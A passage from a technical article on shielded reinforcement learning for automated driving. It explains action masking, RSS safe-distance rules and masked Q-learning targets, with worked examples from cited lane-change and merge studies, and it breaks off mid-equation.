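# Shielded reinforcement learning for autonomous driving decisions

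## What a shield does between a learned driving policy and the car

In shielded reinforcement learning, a learned rule, called the policy, proposes actions, and a separate checker, called the shield, blocks those that fail a stated safety test. In automated driving, the policy controls a car, called the ego vehicle, by mapping what the car observes to an action such as changing lanes or crossing an intersection. Reinforcement learning produces the policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator, but this alone does not rule out dangerous choices. Researchers in formal verification set out the general scheme in 2017 and 2018. Driving researchers have since applied it to highway lane changes, merges and urban intersections, mostly in simulation.

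### A lane change, step by step

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020) describes a system for German highways. Suppose the ego vehicle is in the middle lane and its goal is ahead in the left lane. The policy receives sixteen numbers: the distance and relative speed of six surrounding vehicles (one ahead and one behind in each of three lanes, within 150 m), the ego vehicle's own speed and acceleration, and its distance to the goal along and across the road. A neural network uses these numbers to compute a preference for each maneuver, and "change left" ranks highest.

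The shield tests every maneuver before the policy chooses one. For "change left", a trajectory planner computes a concrete path that allows 2 seconds for the lane change and ends with full braking. A prediction tool computes every position the other vehicles could occupy at each moment, given their physical limits and the traffic rules. If a car is approaching fast from behind in the left lane and the positions it could reach overlap the planned path, "change left" fails the test. The shield records the results in a list called the action mask, with a zero for "change left" and a one for "keep lane". The policy then picks among the maneuvers marked with a one. Here it picks "keep lane", the car receives the planner's trajectory for that maneuver, and the process repeats.

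The ego vehicle never drives the braking stretch, which is used only to check that a safe way out remains when the maneuver ends. If every maneuver fails this check, a fallback controller takes over. In this system, it is a verified adaptive cruise control that stays in the lane and keeps a safe distance. The policy cannot abandon a lane change once it has begun, so safety depends heavily on the check made at the start.

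### How a policy learns

The mathematical frame for all of this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action and not on the earlier history. In the lane-change system the state is the list of sixteen numbers and the action is a maneuver. The reward is +100 for reaching the goal and −100 for a collision, with smaller amounts for driving in the goal's lane, for each metre of progress, and (as a deduction) for following too closely. Learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected return,

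$$R=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t .$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60 percent of its face value.

Many algorithms work through a value function. The action-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. For the best possible policy it satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big],$$

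where $s'$ is the next state. Q-learning nudges its estimates toward the right-hand side after each step. A deep Q-network (DQN), a method from 2013, stores the estimates in a neural network instead of a table. It learns from a buffer of past transitions in random order, and it computes its targets with a second, slowly updated copy of the network, which keeps training stable. An action mask also restricts the maximum over $a'$, so it changes what the network learns as well as what the car does. DQNs remain in use: Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, combine up to eleven of them in one highway system.

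Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in 2017, adjusts the policy directly. It samples actions, estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than the average for its state, and shifts probability toward the better ones. It clips the ratio between new and old probabilities to a narrow band around 1, so that one batch of lucky outcomes cannot change the policy much. In a comparison without the shield, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff found that PPO reached the goal in 93.5 percent of test cases after 5.8 hours of training, compared with 89.7 percent after 11.7 hours for DQN, so they built their shielded system on PPO.

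### Why a trained policy still crashes

During training, exploration causes crashes because the policy has to try actions to learn their consequences, and some of those actions lead to collisions. After training, the cause is partly the reward itself, because a large enough expected gain can outweigh a finite penalty. In the reward function above, the penalty for a crash equals the reward for 100 metres of progress. As an illustration, suppose that squeezing into a tight gap raises the chance of reaching the goal by two percentage points and the chance of a collision by one. The expected gain is $0.02\times100-0.01\times100=+1$, so a perfectly trained policy takes the gap. With a penalty of 1,000 it would not take this gap, but it would still take one that offered the same improvement in the chance of reaching the goal and added less than 0.2 percentage points of collision risk.

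Very large penalties for unsafe actions can also keep a learner from reaching the maximum reward. In a small grid world experiment in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), an unshielded learner with large penalties never reached that maximum, while a shielded learner did.

Even a well-chosen reward does not guarantee safety, because a neural network only approximates the values it learns and can be badly wrong in situations that were rare or absent in training. Methods that limit the expected safety cost, which researchers formalize as constrained MDPs, have the same weakness. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), a lane-changing study, notes that such limits can lower long-run cost without preventing individual hazardous actions early in training. Krasowski (2024) states more generally in her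 dissertation that rewards and constrained optimization achieve safety only in expectation.

Without a shield, a trained policy can still cause many collisions. In the lane-change study, the two unshielded policies caused collisions in 0.8 and 1.3 percent of test scenarios after three million training steps. Each scenario lasts about 12 seconds, so the policies caused roughly one collision for every 15 to 25 minutes of simulated driving.

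### The shield as a test on state and action

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) writes the safety test as a function $\varphi(s,a)$ that equals 1 if the shield has verified action $a$ as safe in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. A sound test may reject harmless actions, but it must never accept a dangerous one. Much of the engineering effort in driving goes into reducing needless rejections.

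The test also has to cover what happens after the next moment, so an action passes only if every state it could lead to still offers another safe action. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a car heading for a cliff. The car has to start braking long before the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened yet, so a check only for imminent contact would trigger too late.

"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding", published in its final form in 2018, is the usual reference for the general scheme. The designer writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "a collision never happens". An algorithm combines this requirement with a coarse model of the environment, treats the result as a game against an adversary, and computes which actions are safe in each state. The resulting shield blocks an action only if the model cannot rule out a later violation,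 a property called minimum interference. In the paper's toy driving example, a car circled a block in a 480-by-480-pixel world with no other traffic and had to avoid the walls. The unshielded DQN was still crashing at the end of the simulation, while the shielded one never crashed. This demonstrates the mechanism but provides very little evidence about how it would perform on real roads.

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that a shield's guarantee holds only relative to its model, because a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly and offers no protection in a state that the model wrongly marks as harmless. In traffic the guarantee is usually narrower still. No shield can guarantee that another driver will not run into the ego vehicle, so many studies prove "legal safety", which does not count unavoidable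 collisions caused by others as violations. This is why driving papers often report at-fault collisions, meaning those that the study's rules attribute to the ego vehicle.

Building the model is also the main practical obstacle. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) attributes the limited use of shielding in reinforcement learning to tools that were separate from the standard Python libraries and to the small number of practitioners who can write the formal models those tools require. The software presented in the paper removes much of the first barrier, but users still have to supply the model for a new environment.

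### Masking, replacement and projection

A shield can act on the policy's decision in several ways. For example, a policy might give "change left" a probability of 0.6, "keep lane" 0.3 and "change right" 0.1 when only "change left" is unsafe.

Masking removes the unsafe maneuver before the choice and rescales the rest:

$$\pi_m(a\mid s)=\frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'\ \text{safe}}\pi(a'\mid s)} .$$

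The probability of "keep lane" rises to 0.75 and that of "change right" to 0.25, and the policy still makes the final selection. However, the shield must test every maneuver at every step. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff attribute most of the extra training time in their system to this testing, since the planner had to generate trajectories for all maneuvers, not just the selected one.

In replacement, the policy chooses an action, such as "change left", and the shield executes a different one if that choice fails the safety test. Pranger and Könighofer list the usual substitutes: a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest computed risk, or the safe action with the highest Q-value. Alshiekh and colleagues proposed that the policy output a ranked list of actions, from which the shield executes the first safe one. Replacement works on a finished policy that will not be retrained,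 and the policy needs no information about the shield. In the Simplex architecture, by contrast, a verified controller takes over driving altogether until conditions allow the learned one to return.

Projection suits continuous commands. If the policy asks for an acceleration of 1.5 m/s² and the largest safe value is 0.4, the shield executes 0.4. In general it solves

$$\tilde a=\arg\min_{\hat a}\ \mathrm{dist}(a,\hat a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \varphi(s,\hat a)=1 .$$

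This needs a meaningful distance between actions, and no obvious one exists between "change left" and "keep lane".

When no action passes, none of these methods works, and the designer needs a fallback. One option is a fallback controller, as in the lane-change example. Pranger and Könighofer's software includes another option, which is to permit the least risky actions. This keeps the car moving but gives up the guarantee for that step.

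Researchers have not settled on one method. Of the 18 driving studies in the survey by Krasowski and colleagues, seven replace unsafe actions, six mask them and five project them. In the survey's own benchmark, on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, all the methods kept the system safe, and agents using replacement learned best on average. Neither task involves traffic, so the ranking may not hold for highway driving.

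### Maneuvers and control commands

Driving decisions come at two levels. Tactical maneuvers are choices such as "change left" or "cross now", and steering and acceleration commands carry them out. One maneuver covers many possible command sequences. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, 2019) uses this to keep prediction tractable by assuming that each road user takes a single high-level action over a fixed time horizon.

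Most driving studies shield maneuvers. Wang and Althoff's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* lists 29 studies of safe reinforcement learning for vehicles, 23 of which use discrete actions. The system of Yan and colleagues is typical, with five actions (faster, idle, slower, lane left, lane right) that the simulator's own controller carries out. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff likewise verify lane changes and intersection crossings on city streets before the car performs them.

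A short list of maneuvers is easy to test exhaustively. However, Wang and Althoff point out that it often requires a separate trajectory planner and can limit the policy to suboptimal behavior, because the best action may lie between two on the list. Their shield works on continuous actions and changes the intended trajectory to the closest safe one.

### Simulators and recorded traffic

The simplest common test bed is highway-env, a lightweight Python simulator from 2018 with ready-made highway, merge and intersection tasks. Its simplicity allows simple shields, such as the one in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which enforces a fixed distance of 20 m and forbids a lane change while another car is alongside. SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator from the German Aerospace Center, simulates large numbers of vehicles with car-following and lane-changing models, so it is useful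 for studying traffic flow.

CARLA renders a three-dimensional world with simulated cameras and lidar. But Yan and colleagues read the positions and speeds of other vehicles directly from the simulator, so their results do not cover sensing errors.

CommonRoad, from the Technical University of Munich, is a library of traffic scenarios and vehicle models. Researchers often combine it with drone recordings of German roads, such as highD for highways and inD for intersections. Tests with these recordings usually rely on log replay, in which the other vehicles repeat their recorded trajectories and do not react to the ego vehicle. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff removed one vehicle from each highD scenario, started the ego vehicle in its place, and made the removed vehicle's final position the goal. Because a replayed car will drive into the back of an ego vehicle that slows down, they excluded collisions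 that the ego vehicle did not cause. By the end of training, their policies changed lanes only about once in five scenarios, so most of the test consisted of staying in lane.

### What to measure

Their results show why a collision rate should be reported alongside the goal-reaching rate, which is the share of test episodes in which the ego vehicle reaches its target in time. The table gives the results for two kinds of policy network, a plain feedforward network and a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which retains information from earlier steps.

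| Policy network | Shield | At-fault collisions | Goal-reaching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | no | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| LSTM | yes | 0.0% | 87.5% |
| Feedforward | no | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Feedforward | yes | 0.0% | 75.4% |

The shield eliminated the collisions but reduced the feedforward policy's successes by more than a fifth. Mean speeds barely changed, and all the policies drove about as fast as the human drivers in the recordings. Collision and speed results alone would therefore not have shown the drop in successes.

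*Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026) tests a shield for cars trying to join a platoon, a closely spaced convoy of automated vehicles. The shield permits a lane change only if the time-to-collision, the time until two vehicles would meet at their present speeds, is at least 2 seconds. Collision rates fell below 0.001, but the cars abandoned the maneuvers that would otherwise have ended in collisions.

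An evaluation should also report travel time or speed, since a car can reach its goal every time by waiting for an empty road. It should include how often the shield overrides the policy or the fallback controller drives, because a car that never collides may have a competent policy or a poor one that the shield constantly corrects. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* warns that frequent intervention during learning can make the policy depend on the external controller.

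Some studies measure near misses as well as collisions. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports proximity risk and minimum distance alongside the collision rate on four highway-env tasks. It also runs the same DQN policy with and without the shield, so that a difference in collisions comes from the filtering rather than a different training run.

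## Safe-distance rules as the test for a lane change or merge

A shield can test a lane change by comparing the gap to each surrounding car with a required minimum. The best-known rules for that minimum are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed them at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and described them in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Since no car can prevent every collision, they aimed for one that never causes a crash and that compensates for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

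RSS suits a shield because the check needs only present positions and speeds. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes each rule as a condition that a computer can check instantly, paired with a "proper response", a way of driving that avoids a collision if it begins while the condition still holds.

### The distance to the car ahead

Take a rear car at speed $v_r$ behind a front car at speed $v_f$. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car suddenly brakes at $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$, the hardest braking that the rule allows for. The rear car needs a response time $\rho$ before it reacts, and during that time it may even be accelerating, at up to $a_{\max,\text{accel}}$. It therefore covers

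$$v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\max,\text{accel}}\,\rho^2$$

and reaches the speed $v_r+\rho\,a_{\max,\text{accel}}$. From then on it brakes at $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$, a gentler rate that it must at least achieve. A car that brakes from speed $v$ at a constant rate $a$ needs $v^2/(2a)$ to stop, so the rear car travels a further

$$\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\max,\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\min,\text{brake}}}.$$

The front car, meanwhile, travels $v_f^2/(2a_{\max,\text{brake}})$ before it stops. The required gap, from the front bumper of the rear car to the back of the front car, is the difference:

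$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\max,\text{accel}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\max,\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\min,\text{brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\max,\text{brake}}}\right]_+$$

The bracket with the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

The formula compares only the two stopping points. This is enough to rule out an earlier collision under the proof's assumption that the rear car brakes more gently than the front car. After the two speeds become equal, the front car is the slower one, and the gap shrinks until both cars stop. The smallest gap therefore occurs at either the beginning or the end. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the longitudinal rules with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix software decisions with physical motion. Their proof relies on the fact that, throughout the drive, the rear car's stopping point under gentle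 braking is no farther ahead than the front car's stopping point under hard braking.

### The sideways distance and the proper response

Two cars can collide only if they are too close both along the road and across it, so RSS needs a lateral distance as well. Let car 1 be to the left of car 2, and count sideways speeds $v_1$ and $v_2$ as positive toward the right. The worst case is that both cars accelerate toward each other at a sideways rate $a_{\text{lat}}$ for the response time and then reduce their sideways speed at a rate $b_{\text{lat}}$. By the time the sideways movement ends, car 1 has shifted to the right by

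$$s_1=v_1\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{lat}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_1+a_{\text{lat}}\,\rho)^2}{2b_{\text{lat}}}$$

and car 2 by

$$s_2=v_2\rho-\tfrac12 a_{\text{lat}}\,\rho^2-\frac{(v_2-a_{\text{lat}}\,\rho)^2}{2b_{\text{lat}}},$$

where a negative value means a shift to the left. The required distance between their sides is

$$d_{\text{lat}}=\mu+[\,s_1-s_2\,]_+ .$$

The margin $\mu$ covers the slight swaying of any car within its lane.

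For example, with a response time of 1 s, lateral acceleration of 0.2 m/s², lateral braking of 0.8 m/s² and a margin of 0.1 m, two cars driving straight ahead need 0.35 m of lateral distance between them. If the left car starts moving right at 1 m/s, they need about 2.2 m. Cars 1.8 m wide in the middle of adjacent 3.5 m lanes are 1.7 m apart, so the lateral distance becomes unsafe almost as soon as a lane change begins. From that moment, the longitudinal gap has to be sufficient.

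A situation is dangerous when the longitudinal and lateral distances are both too short, and the proper response depends on which became too short last. If it was the longitudinal distance, the rear car may accelerate no harder than $a_{\max,\text{accel}}$ during its response time, and must then brake at $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$ but is otherwise unrestricted. If it was the lateral distance, both cars must bring their lateral speed to zero after the response time, and may then move sideways only away from each other.

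If the other driver fails to respond, the car must also brake or swerve when doing so would avoid the collision, provided the maneuver does not break its obligations toward anyone else.

### What the rules guarantee

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur on a multi-lane road if every car follows the proper response at all times. The proof is by induction over time. Two cars start at a safe distance and can collide only after their situation has become dangerous. From every dangerous situation, the proper response leads either back to a safe one or to a state in which the cars no longer approach each other.

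The result is weaker for a single car among human drivers. A rear car that responds properly will not hit the car in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$ and does not reverse. The rear car must also respond within $\rho$ and brake at least as hard as $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$, which may not be possible on ice. The calculation also assumes that position and speed are measured correctly.

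The limits assumed for acceleration and braking determine how much misbehavior by other drivers the rule protects against. Assuming infinite braking for the front car would cover every case, but the rear car would then have to treat each moving car ahead as a stationary obstacle, which is impractical in normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values. IEEE standard 2846, published in 2022, covers the assumptions in such safety models, but anyone who builds a shield must still choose values for the cars, roads and weather in question.

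### From the rule to a lane-change test

Before changing lanes, an ego vehicle must apply the distance formula to three neighboring vehicles, and its role in the formula is not the same for all three.

| Neighbor | Rear car in the formula | Front car in the formula | Who must keep the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader in the current lane | Ego vehicle | Leader | Ego vehicle, until it is clear of the lane |
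| Leader in the target lane | Ego vehicle | Leader | Ego vehicle |
| Follower in the target lane | Follower | Ego vehicle | Ego vehicle on entering, follower afterwards |

The follower is the difficult case because the response time and gentle braking in the formula are now those of another driver, probably a human, and the ego vehicle can only assume them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different values for people and machines, since a computer usually reacts sooner and can brake more effectively. At the same speeds, a shield that uses such values will require a larger gap when the ego vehicle is in front of a human driver than when it is behind one.

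Responsibility after a cut-in depends on which safe distance, longitudinal or lateral, was lost last. If the ego vehicle moves over when the follower in the next lane is already too close behind, the sideways movement makes the situation dangerous. The ego vehicle must therefore stop moving sideways, and a follower who was driving straight has nothing to correct. If the ego vehicle enters with a sufficient gap and the gap later becomes too short, the follower must brake.

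On-ramps complicate safe-distance rules because the ramp and the highway run in different directions until they join. A car on the ramp has a high sideways speed relative to the highway, so the rules, taken literally, would make drivers with the right of way slow down for it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore measure each car's movement along its own route. A car without priority may still enter if the car with priority can stop in time, an exception they consider crucial in dense traffic.

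A gap that is sufficient when the maneuver begins may also shrink before it ends. *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (He, Huang and Lv, 2023) therefore multiplies the required distance by a factor greater than 1 for lane changes. *eRSS-RAMP* (Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2024) instead projects the vehicles' positions forward. Its merging rule assumes that the car behind accelerates as hard as it can for the first half of the lane change, and requires that car to still be a full RSS distance from the ego vehicle at that point. The ego vehicle must also finish the maneuver a full RSS distance behind the car ahead. If no such gap appears, the ego vehicle stops before the end of the ramp.

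The projection shows how much extra distance the simple factor has to cover. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 25 m/s and the follower at 30 m/s, with a lane change that takes 4 seconds and a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s². In the first 2 seconds, the follower gains 10 m through its higher speed and 4 m by accelerating, so the gap at the start must be 14 m longer than the RSS distance. Strictly, it must be even longer, because the follower has sped up by then and needs more room to stop.

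### Why one formula gives 120 m and another 22 m

Those speeds also show how much depends on the assumptions. With a response time of 1 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², gentle braking of 4 m/s² and hard braking of 8 m/s², a car at 30 m/s behind a car at 25 m/s needs

$$30+1+\frac{32^2}{8}-\frac{25^2}{16}\approx 30+1+128-39=120\ \text{m}.$$

In the lane-change study from the opening section, Krasowski and colleagues use a shorter formula. With $v_f$ now standing for the following car and $v_l$ for the leading one, it is

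$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v_f^2-v_l^2}{2a_{\max}}+v_f\,t_{\text{react}},$$

where both cars brake at 11.5 m/s², a typical maximum for a midsize car, and the reaction time is 0.32 s. The result is $12+9.6\approx22$ m.

Replacing the assumptions one at a time shows where the difference comes from. Increasing the response time from 0.32 s to 1 s raises the distance from 22 m to 42 m. Letting the rear car accelerate while it responds raises it to 48 m. Assuming that the front car brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 11.5 lowers it to 36 m, since the front car then rolls further before it stops. Assuming that the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 11.5 adds the remaining 84 m. A faster computer would not help much. Hasuo's example values differ from these only in the response time, which is 0.3 s, and the formula still gives 87 m.

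The long distance therefore results mostly from a commitment to brake gently. The short one is correct for a car that reacts in a third of a second and uses its full braking power on a dry road. Krasowski and colleagues use the short distance only in the reward, where the penalty for a gap of half the safe distance is 10 points, compared with 100 for a crash. Their shield relies on the set-based prediction described earlier. An optimistic distance is acceptable in the reward because a penalty doesn't block any actions. A shield that used 22 m as its limit would rely on the car always being able to brake at 11.5 m/s².

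### What time-to-collision misses

Many learned driving systems use a simpler check, time-to-collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a variant of the deep Q-network proposes maneuvers, and a time-to-collision check tests whether they are safe. For a lane change, the check covers the car ahead in the current lane and the cars ahead and behind in the target lane. If any value falls below its threshold, the car does not start the lane change, or steers back if it has already begun.

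The table compares the minimum gaps under the three tests, using the parameter values above and the 2-second time-to-collision limit from the platoon-joining study described earlier.

| Speed of rear and front car | RSS | Equal hard braking, 0.32 s reaction | Time-to-collision of 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 25 m/s | 120 m | 22 m | 10 m |
| 30 and 30 m/s | 103 m | 10 m | No minimum |
| 25 and 30 m/s | 61 m | No minimum | No minimum |

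The lower rows show the main weakness of time-to-collision. When both cars drive at the same speed, the closing speed is zero and the time-to-collision is infinite, so a one-metre gap at 30 m/s passes the test. The measure assumes that neither car changes speed, but a short gap is dangerous because a car may brake suddenly.

The 10 m gap in the top row is also too short. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car takes 1 s to respond, the gap falls to 1 m with the rear car 13 m/s faster, and no braking can then prevent the crash. Checking again at every step does not solve this, because the first warning comes when the front car is already braking.

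Time-to-collision still has advantages. It requires no assumptions about another driver's brakes or reactions, and it allows merges into far more gaps in heavy traffic, where RSS distances of 100 m would rule out most merges (a later section discusses this problem). It can serve as a warning signal or a training penalty, but it can't support a claim that a car will never cause a collision, because it doesn't establish that the car will stay safe after the check.

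### RSS as a safety mask for learned policies

He and colleagues built the clearest example of using RSS as an action mask. Their policy chooses among five actions (keep going, accelerate, decelerate, change left, change right) in the traffic simulator SUMO, where the other cars follow a standard car-following model. During training, a second network learns to disturb the policy's observations and the environment's behavior as harmfully as it can within set bounds, so that the policy becomes robust to such disturbances.

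The mask uses a version of the RSS distance that limits jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, so that the rear car eases into its braking. In the 30 and 25 m/s case, a car that builds up to 4 m/s² over one second would need about 88 m by this formula, which has no separate delay before braking begins. Before each decision, the mask compares the gaps with the required distances and removes actions as follows:

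- It removes "accelerate" if the car ahead is too close.
- It removes "decelerate" if the car behind is too close.
- It removes a lane change if the front or rear car in that lane is closer than the enlarged distance.

These conditions use the RSS distance but not the RSS response. When the gap ahead is too short, RSS requires the ego vehicle to brake, but the mask only forbids it to accelerate and leaves "keep going" available. The condition for the car behind can even rule out the braking that RSS requires. Suppose the ego vehicle is too close to a slower car, another car is tailgating it, and both neighboring lanes are full. The mask then removes every action except "keep going", and the ego vehicle drives on toward the slower car. Under RSS it would have to brake, and the tailgater would be responsible for the gap behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left out duties toward the car behind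 because they can contradict the duty to brake for the car ahead. Without such duties, a car can work out its obligation to each neighbor separately and obey the strictest.

He and colleagues nevertheless describe the mask as a guarantee of collision safety in training and testing. They report that the complete method drastically reduced collisions in simulation, and that experiments with a real automated vehicle confirmed its effectiveness. These results support using the mask as a filter alongside robust training. The formal guarantee of RSS does not extend to the mask, however, because the proof requires the prescribed braking response as well as the safe distance. A designer who wants the guarantee has to add a controller that brakes this way, for example as the backup in a switching architecture.

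Other teams have also combined RSS with reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues mention SRD, a 2024 system in which Hu and others used RSS with lane-changing models and a learned policy to balance safety and efficiency. In *Reliable safety decision-making for autonomous vehicles*, Niu, Wang and colleagues (2024) build an RSS-based safety assurance into the learning method. In *SECRM-2D*, Shi, Smirnov and colleagues (2024) aim for analytic safety guarantees in a learned controller that handles both speed and lane changes.

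Lin and colleagues' results give some idea of how RSS distances affect the speed of a merge, although their planner involves no learning. In a MATLAB/Simulink simulation, the ego vehicle had to join a lane next to a car accelerating from 16 to 22 m/s.

| Planner | Merge length | Merge time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, constant speed | 300 m | 13.5 s | 22.2 m/s |
| Gaussian-based, with speed planning | 160 m | 12.8 s | 12.5 m/s |
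| RSS-based, other car does not cooperate | 128 m | 4.8 s | 26.7 m/s |
| RSS-based, other car cooperates | 75 m | 3.4 s | 22.2 m/s |

In the paper's headline result, the cooperative version merges in 53 percent less distance and 73.5 percent less time than the Gaussian-based planner. In that version, the cars exchange radio messages and the other car slows down to make room. Without cooperation, the reductions are 20 percent in distance and 63 percent in time. The safe-distance rule did not slow the merge, because the planner could adjust its speed to reach a suitable gap. But the test included only one neighboring car, so it is weak evidence of how the planner would perform on a ramp where every gap is short.

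Learned merging still produces some collisions in heavier traffic, even with a shield. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) combines a shield with a limit on the expected safety cost, and its collision rates were lower than the baseline methods' throughout. The exact rate for medium traffic is uncertain because the paper gives 0.05 but explains it as 2 collisions in 400 runs, which is 0.005. The paper also notes that an earlier method reached zero collisions only after careful tuning, and it proposes automatically tuning its own cost limits and how many steps ahead the shield predicts.

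In 2026, Yan and colleagues reported almost no training collisions in nearly all of their tests, which cover two-lane driving, merging from a ramp, exiting, and harder versions of each with adversarial traffic. Their largest gains over other methods came in exiting and in the adversarial tests, where the other methods tended to do worse on safety, task completion or both. Their score for merging subtracts as many points for one collision as the episode has steps, while driving at the desired speed throughout adds only 70 percent of that number. These results are for the complete system, which has several cooperating networks, so they don't isolate the effect of a distance rule.

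## Masking unsafe maneuvers in deep Q-learning

A deep Q-network (DQN) is easy to combine with an action mask. In each state, the network computes one value per maneuver, and the car normally takes the maneuver with the highest value, so the mask only has to remove the values of unsafe maneuvers before the comparison. But the network still learns wrong values unless the learning target also uses the mask.

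### Choosing among the allowed maneuvers

At each decision, the system goes through these steps:

1. The network computes $Q(s,a)$ for every maneuver.
2. The shield tests every maneuver and writes the mask.
3. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, the system explores by picking a random maneuver from those that passed.
4. Otherwise, it takes the allowed maneuver with the highest value.
5. The car carries out the maneuver, and the system stores the state, maneuver, reward and next state for training.

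If $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of maneuvers that passed, step 4 is

$$a=\arg\max_{a'\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)}Q(s,a').$$

Implementations usually set the Q-values of masked maneuvers to minus infinity. Setting them to zero would make a masked maneuver rank highest whenever all the allowed ones have negative values.

The restriction in step 3 matters most early in training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Lane Change Decision-making through Deep Reinforcement Learning with Rule-based Constraints*, start with $\varepsilon=1$ and multiply it by 0.99985 at each step until it reaches 0.03, which takes about 23,000 steps. If exploration ignores the mask, any random choice in that period can be a lane change into another car.

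The set of allowed maneuvers must also never be empty, or the maximum is undefined. In *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) solve this by assuming that driving straight is always safe. This keeps the algorithm running, but driving straight can be unsafe in real traffic.

### Why the mask has to enter the learning target

The target that a DQN learns toward includes the value of the best maneuver in the next state. Suppose the ego vehicle has just closed up behind a slow truck and received a reward of 1. In the next state, the network gives "change left" a value of 8.2, "keep lane" 6.1 and "change right" 4.0. Another car is alongside on the left, so the mask removes "change left". With a discount factor of 0.95, the two possible targets are

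$$y_{\text{unmasked}}=1+0.95\times8.2=8.79,\qquad y_{\text{masked}}=1+0.95\times6.1\approx6.80.$$

The unmasked target includes the value of overtaking the truck, which the shield blocks. The network therefore learns a value of 8.79 for closing up behind the truck, about 2 points above the true value of 6.80. If the car could instead have changed lanes to the right one step earlier, for a true value of 7.5, the network would still rank closing up higher, and the car would get only 6.80.

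The inflated target makes the car slower and leads it into situations where the shield has to intervene. It doesn't directly cause a collision, because the mask still blocks the lane change itself.

Ordinary Q-learning corrects an overestimate when the learner tries the action and gets a worse result than predicted. Here the car never moves into the left lane in that state, so no experience corrects the 8.2, which the network extrapolated from similar states with an open lane. The error also spreads backward through the targets, and ten steps earlier it still adds about 1.2 points to the value of any route that leads to the truck.

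Kalweit and colleagues fix this by restricting the maximum in the target:

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s')}Q(s',a').$$

The mask here is for the next state $s'$, so the system has to compute it for every transition it samples or store it with the transition. Double DQN, a common variant, uses one network to pick the next action and a second to evaluate it, and the mask should be applied when picking the action.

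A small example in the same paper shows that masking only at action selection can give the wrong policy. The learner first chooses between two branches. The upper branch returns +3 through a forbidden state or +1 by a safe path, while the lower branch is safe and returns +2. With an unmasked target, the learner takes the upper branch for the +3, but the mask blocks that path and it gets only +1. With a masked target, the learner values the upper branch at +1 and takes the lower one.

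Kalweit and colleagues then added more tempting branches and compared their method with a learner that received an infinite penalty for entering a forbidden state. Learning with the masked target took 25 percent fewer samples with one extra branch and up to 90 percent fewer with ten.

The driving test used SUMO with 20 to 80 vehicles. The policy chose between keeping the lane, changing left and changing right, and earned rewards for staying close to a desired speed. The mask combined a collision check, the German keep-right rule and a limit of two lane changes in 10 seconds. All the methods learned from the same 500,000 transitions, collected with random driving. The network with the masked target obeyed every constraint and drove fast. The network that applied the mask only when selecting actions did not change lanes in any of its ten training runs.

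That difference is surprisingly large, and the lane-change limit may explain part of it. To apply the limit, the system has to predict how many lane changes the policy will make over the next five decisions. It learns this number one step at a time,

$$J_h(s,a)=j+J_{h-1}(s',a^*),$$

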